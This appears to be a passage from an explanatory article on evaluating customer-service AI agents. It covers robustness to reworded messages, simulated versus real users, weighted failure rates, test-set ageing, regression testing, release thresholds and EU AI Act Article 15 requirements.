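In the most direct test, Ríos-García and colleagues varied how much o3 reasoned before counting a list. Its accuracy hardly changed, and the accuracy gap between types of item tended to grow. In a separate test, three of the models worked as agents that could run Python code, which can count a list exactly. Their accuracy rose, but the gap also widened, apparently because the type of item affected how they used the tool. A shop whose agent needs a reliable count would do better to have ordinary code count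 the items and give the agent the result.

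## Whether test results predict behaviour with real users

A good score justifies releasing an agent only if the test resembles the work the agent will do. The shop's agent might handle every variant of the kettle request and still fail customers who write in ways the tester didn't anticipate. Even a realistic test goes out of date as the shop's customers and policies change.

### Real users and simulated ones

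The most direct evidence comes from tests of whole conversations, in which a language model usually plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulated customers with 451 people. Both groups did the same 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A team that tested only with that model would have expected the agent to fail on about 22% of tasks, but it failed on about 36% with people.

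The simulated customers wrote differently from the real people. These figures compare the participants with GPT-4o:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted these features with word lists and simple patterns, so the percentages are approximate. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated users create an "easy mode" by cooperating and supplying details early. This is plausible, but they did not vary one trait at a time to see which ones helped the agent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found that simulated users' messages were wordier, easier to read and had fewer grammatical errors than real users' messages.

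Real users also leave more out at the start. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), people revealed 56% of their task in their first message, while general-purpose models told to act as users revealed much more. The kettle request likewise gives the product, the date, the damage and the demand all at once, when many customers would just write "my kettle is broken". A tester who only rewords complete requests won't find out whether the agent asks when the customer bought the kettle.

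Tests with a simulated user can get an agent's average success rate nearly right and still be wrong about particular tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 18 shopping tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, so its average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%. But on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of these differences, because each level had so few tasks and a task that fails five times may succeed on the sixth.

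Success rates also differed between groups of users, which the average did not show. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower figure comes from only 22 people. The overall gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Wording may not explain the whole gap, but a test with one standard simulated customer would not have revealed it.

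A tougher simulator is not necessarily more realistic, because an agent can also fail when the simulated customer is confused. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to imitate users, and GPT-4o's success in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They take this drop as a sign of realism. But all four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested produced lower success rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' poor grasp of the role. In *Towards User Simulators*, most of the specially trained simulators produced "empty" turns 18.6% to 50.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for people.

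How human a simulator sounds doesn't show how well it predicts results with real users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people read pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, so they could not reliably tell the difference, but this doesn't show that agents would succeed equally often with real and simulated users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of medical advice, models scored better with simulated users than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

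Better prompts may not make simulated users behave more like real ones. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded 61% of the time with people on a successor to τ-bench. When Llama played the user, the agents' success rate was closest to that figure when Llama used none of the methods for imitating individual users.

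Simulators may still be good enough for choosing between agents, since a test that raises every agent's score equally will still rank them correctly. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each compared people with simulators on only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same.

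The study also shows that people and automatic checks can disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. The 63.6% comes from a program that compared the final state of the database with the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program may reject a good solution, while a customer who reads "your refund is on its way" may judge the conversation successful because they can't see that the agent has paid the wrong account.

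### Weighting changes by how often they occur

A tester can make a score more realistic by weighting each kind of change by how often it appears in the shop's customer messages. She might draw 500 conversations at random from the agent's logs and sort the first message of each by form, such as tidy, misspelt or rambling. She should use only first messages because customers often rephrase when the agent misunderstands them, and would otherwise be counted twice. If wᵢ is the share of messages in form i and fᵢ is the flip rate for that form, the expected flip rate is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

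Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers write in two forms:

| Form | Share of traffic | Flip rate | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few typos | 95% | 1% | 950 |
| Rambling | 5% | 20% | 1,000 |
| Both | 100% | 1.95% | 1,950 |

The unweighted average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, which would predict 10,500 failures, more than five times the true number. If 95% of customers rambled instead, the true rate would be 19.05% and the unweighted average would be far too low.

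The weights are also estimates. If 25 of the 500 messages ramble, the true share of rambling messages could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 7.3%, which puts the overall rate between about 1.6% and 2.4%.

The weighted rate is right for predicting the total number of failures, but it is a poor measure of fairness. The agent has a one in five chance of failing a customer who rambles, even though the weighted rate is only 1.95%. If older customers or speakers of a particular dialect write in the rarer form, the shop should report the failure rate for that form separately, however small its share of the traffic.

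A team with plenty of logs could skip the variants and have staff decide the right outcome for a random sample of real messages. This would give a better estimate of how often the agent fails, because the messages weren't invented. But each real message arrives in only one form, so if the agent fails on it, the team can't tell whether the wording caused the failure. It therefore makes sense to use real messages to measure the failure rate and variants to find the causes. Even real logs omit people who have given up on the agent and customers the shop has yet to attract.

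### How a set of known cases ages

If the shop extends its refund limit from thirty days to sixty, a test case with "deny" as the expected answer for a 45-day-old purchase becomes wrong, and an agent that follows the new policy will fail it. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, customers will ask to cancel them, and a test set that covers only kettles and toasters won't measure how the agent responds.

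The test set also becomes less informative as the team fixes the agent, because the agent comes to fit the cases its developers keep seeing. A post on the blog tianpan.co suggests catching outdated cases by giving each one an expiry date, typically after 90 days, when someone must check that its expected outcome is still right. The 90-day period is a rule of thumb, like the post's other numbers, and a policy change should trigger a check immediately.

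Langfuse's *Golden dataset evaluation*, a guide from a company that sells testing software, recommends adding new cases from production, especially failures. It suggests collecting conversations that users marked with a thumbs-down and having an expert supply the correct answer. This is a good way to stop old faults from returning. But a set built from complaints is harder than ordinary traffic, so its score doesn't estimate how often the agent fails. The team needs a separate random sample to estimate that rate.

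Langfuse's guide also advises teams to merge near-identical phrasings and keep only the hardest one or two, so that a single question doesn't dominate the average. That is sensible for known cases, but applying it to the variants would ruin a gold teaming test. Langfuse is right that a team shouldn't retire a case just because the agent keeps passing it, since the agent can still fail it if the next update breaks something.

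To limit the effect of tuning, the team can hide some test cases from the people who repair the agent. It can also keep whole kinds of perturbation out of development. For example, developers might work with typos, paraphrases and extra context, while someone else keeps texting style and second-language phrasing for the final test. But if the team tries ten versions of the agent and releases the one that scores best on the hidden cases, it has tuned the agent to those cases and needs new ones for the next release.

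### What to do after a flip

Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund because it applied the thirty-day limit to a toaster the customer mentioned in passing. The quickest fix is to add an instruction to apply the limit only to the item the customer wants to return, but a new instruction can also affect unrelated requests.

A better tool would remove more of the risk. The agent could identify the item and pass its order number to ordinary code, which would look up the date and calculate whether the refund is within the limit. The agent could then no longer get the arithmetic wrong, whatever the customer's wording, though it could still choose the wrong item.

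The shop could run a spelling corrector on misspelt messages before the agent sees them. The corrector needs to leave names, numbers and order references unchanged, or it may turn an unusual brand name into an ordinary word. If the agent also sees the original message, it can notice where the two versions differ.

A team that can train its own model could add variants to the training data. This costs more, and the team has to do it again when it changes models. The model may also learn the rewordings it saw without getting better at others.

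Finally, the agent can hand doubtful claims to a person. This suits faults that the team can't fix quickly, as long as the agent recognises the affected claims as doubtful. An agent that confidently applies the limit to the toaster won't ask for help. The team also has to count the referrals, because an agent could avoid all wrong decisions by referring every claim, which would save no work.

There is reason to doubt that repairs carry over reliably to changes the developers haven't seen. The worked solutions that Mirzadeh and colleagues provided, for instance, helped only some models to ignore irrelevant remarks. The failed attempt to make a simulator more human is a similar warning about instructions, since improving some habits made others worse. Neither experiment tested repairs to a customer service agent, so a team should measure the effect on its own. These invented flip rates show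 what it might find after adding the instruction about the toaster:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extra context, cases the developers used | 13% | 2% |
| Extra context, hidden cases | 13% | 6% |
| Second-language phrasing, hidden cases | 9% | 9% |

The first row overstates the agent's improvement, which falls from eleven points to seven on requests the developers hadn't seen. The repair did not help customers who write in a second language. If the team had tested only the first row, it would have expected almost no failures with rambling customers and seen three times as many as it expected.

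### Testing again after an update

An agent can change even if nobody touches its code, for example when the developer of its language model releases a new version. Donheiser (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, gives the example of an agent that passes all its ordinary software tests after an update but then starts searching the web whenever a user says "Hello".

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The team runs the old and new versions on identical cases and variants, so it should freeze the set of cases during the comparison. As Langfuse advises, it compares the results message by message, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

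Red Hat suggests sending each query eight times and requiring a minimum success rate, such as 85%, so an agent needs at least seven successes to pass. This test is noisy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would fail it 19% of the time, while one with a 75% success rate would pass it 37% of the time. Donheiser advises teams to start with a threshold five to ten per cent below their target if they get too many false alarms. But with eight runs, lowering the threshold from 85% to 80% would make no difference, because six successes are only 75% and the agent would still need seven. More runs, or one threshold for the combined results of many queries, would work better.

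### Setting a release threshold

Donheiser suggests that a mature agent should choose tools with 90% accuracy and a new one with 75%. Those may be realistic expectations for developers, but it is better to set the threshold by how much harm a failure does, because a customer who wrongly loses a refund is harmed just as much when the agent is new.

Suppose each request the agent handles correctly saves the shop s pounds in staff time, and each wrong decision costs c pounds. With a failure rate of q, the agent is worth using if (1 − q)s is greater than qc, which means:

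q < s / (s + c)

If s is £3 and c is £20, the agent can fail on up to 13% of requests before it costs more than it saves. If a wrong decision costs £300, the limit is 1%. A mistake by an agent that advises on medicine doses might cost £30,000 or more, which puts the limit at 0.01% or lower. To be 95% confident that the agent meets a 0.01% limit, the tester would need to see it handle about 30,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure. A gold teaming test of a few hundred messages cannot provide that assurance, so such an agent needs other safeguards, such as a pharmacist who checks each answer.

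Here q must include every failure on real traffic, not just flips. The refund classifier in the worked example failed on 8 of its 100 unaltered, tidy messages. That is below 13%, but with only 100 messages the true rate could be as high as 15%, so the shop should test more before deciding. It should also allow for the test being easier than real use. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the failure rate with people was 1.6 times the rate with the most favourable simulator.

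Mistakes seldom cost the same, but the formula weights them equally. Wrongly approving a refund costs the shop the price of a kettle, wrongly refusing one may lose the shop a customer, and a needless referral takes a few minutes. The shop can multiply the rate of each mistake by its cost and add the results. It may also want a separate limit for any group of customers who fare much worse than the rest, because they bear the failures without sharing in the shop's savings. It should still test for attacks, because this calculation leaves out their cost.

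A shop that is still unsure can give the agent a small share of its customers first and have staff check every decision. A few hundred real claims would give a better estimate of the agent's failure rate than thousands of generated ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a minimum of robustness from high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as many recruitment and credit scoring systems, and some systems in regulated products. A shop's refund agent would probably not count.

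The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings, in particular those due to "interaction with natural persons or other systems". This seems broad enough to cover a customer's misspelling or a changed date format. A separate paragraph covers attacks by unauthorised third parties, so the Act makes much the same distinction as that between gold and red teaming. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, reads the robustness and cybersecurity requirements together as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

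Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not require gold teaming or any other particular test, and it sets no minimum score. Under the article, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Companies must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the paragraph that requires this doesn't mention robustness scores.

The Act's rules on risk management require companies to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A gold teaming test could supply part of the evidence of compliance, but only if the company sets the threshold before seeing the score.

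The requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help companies comply. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
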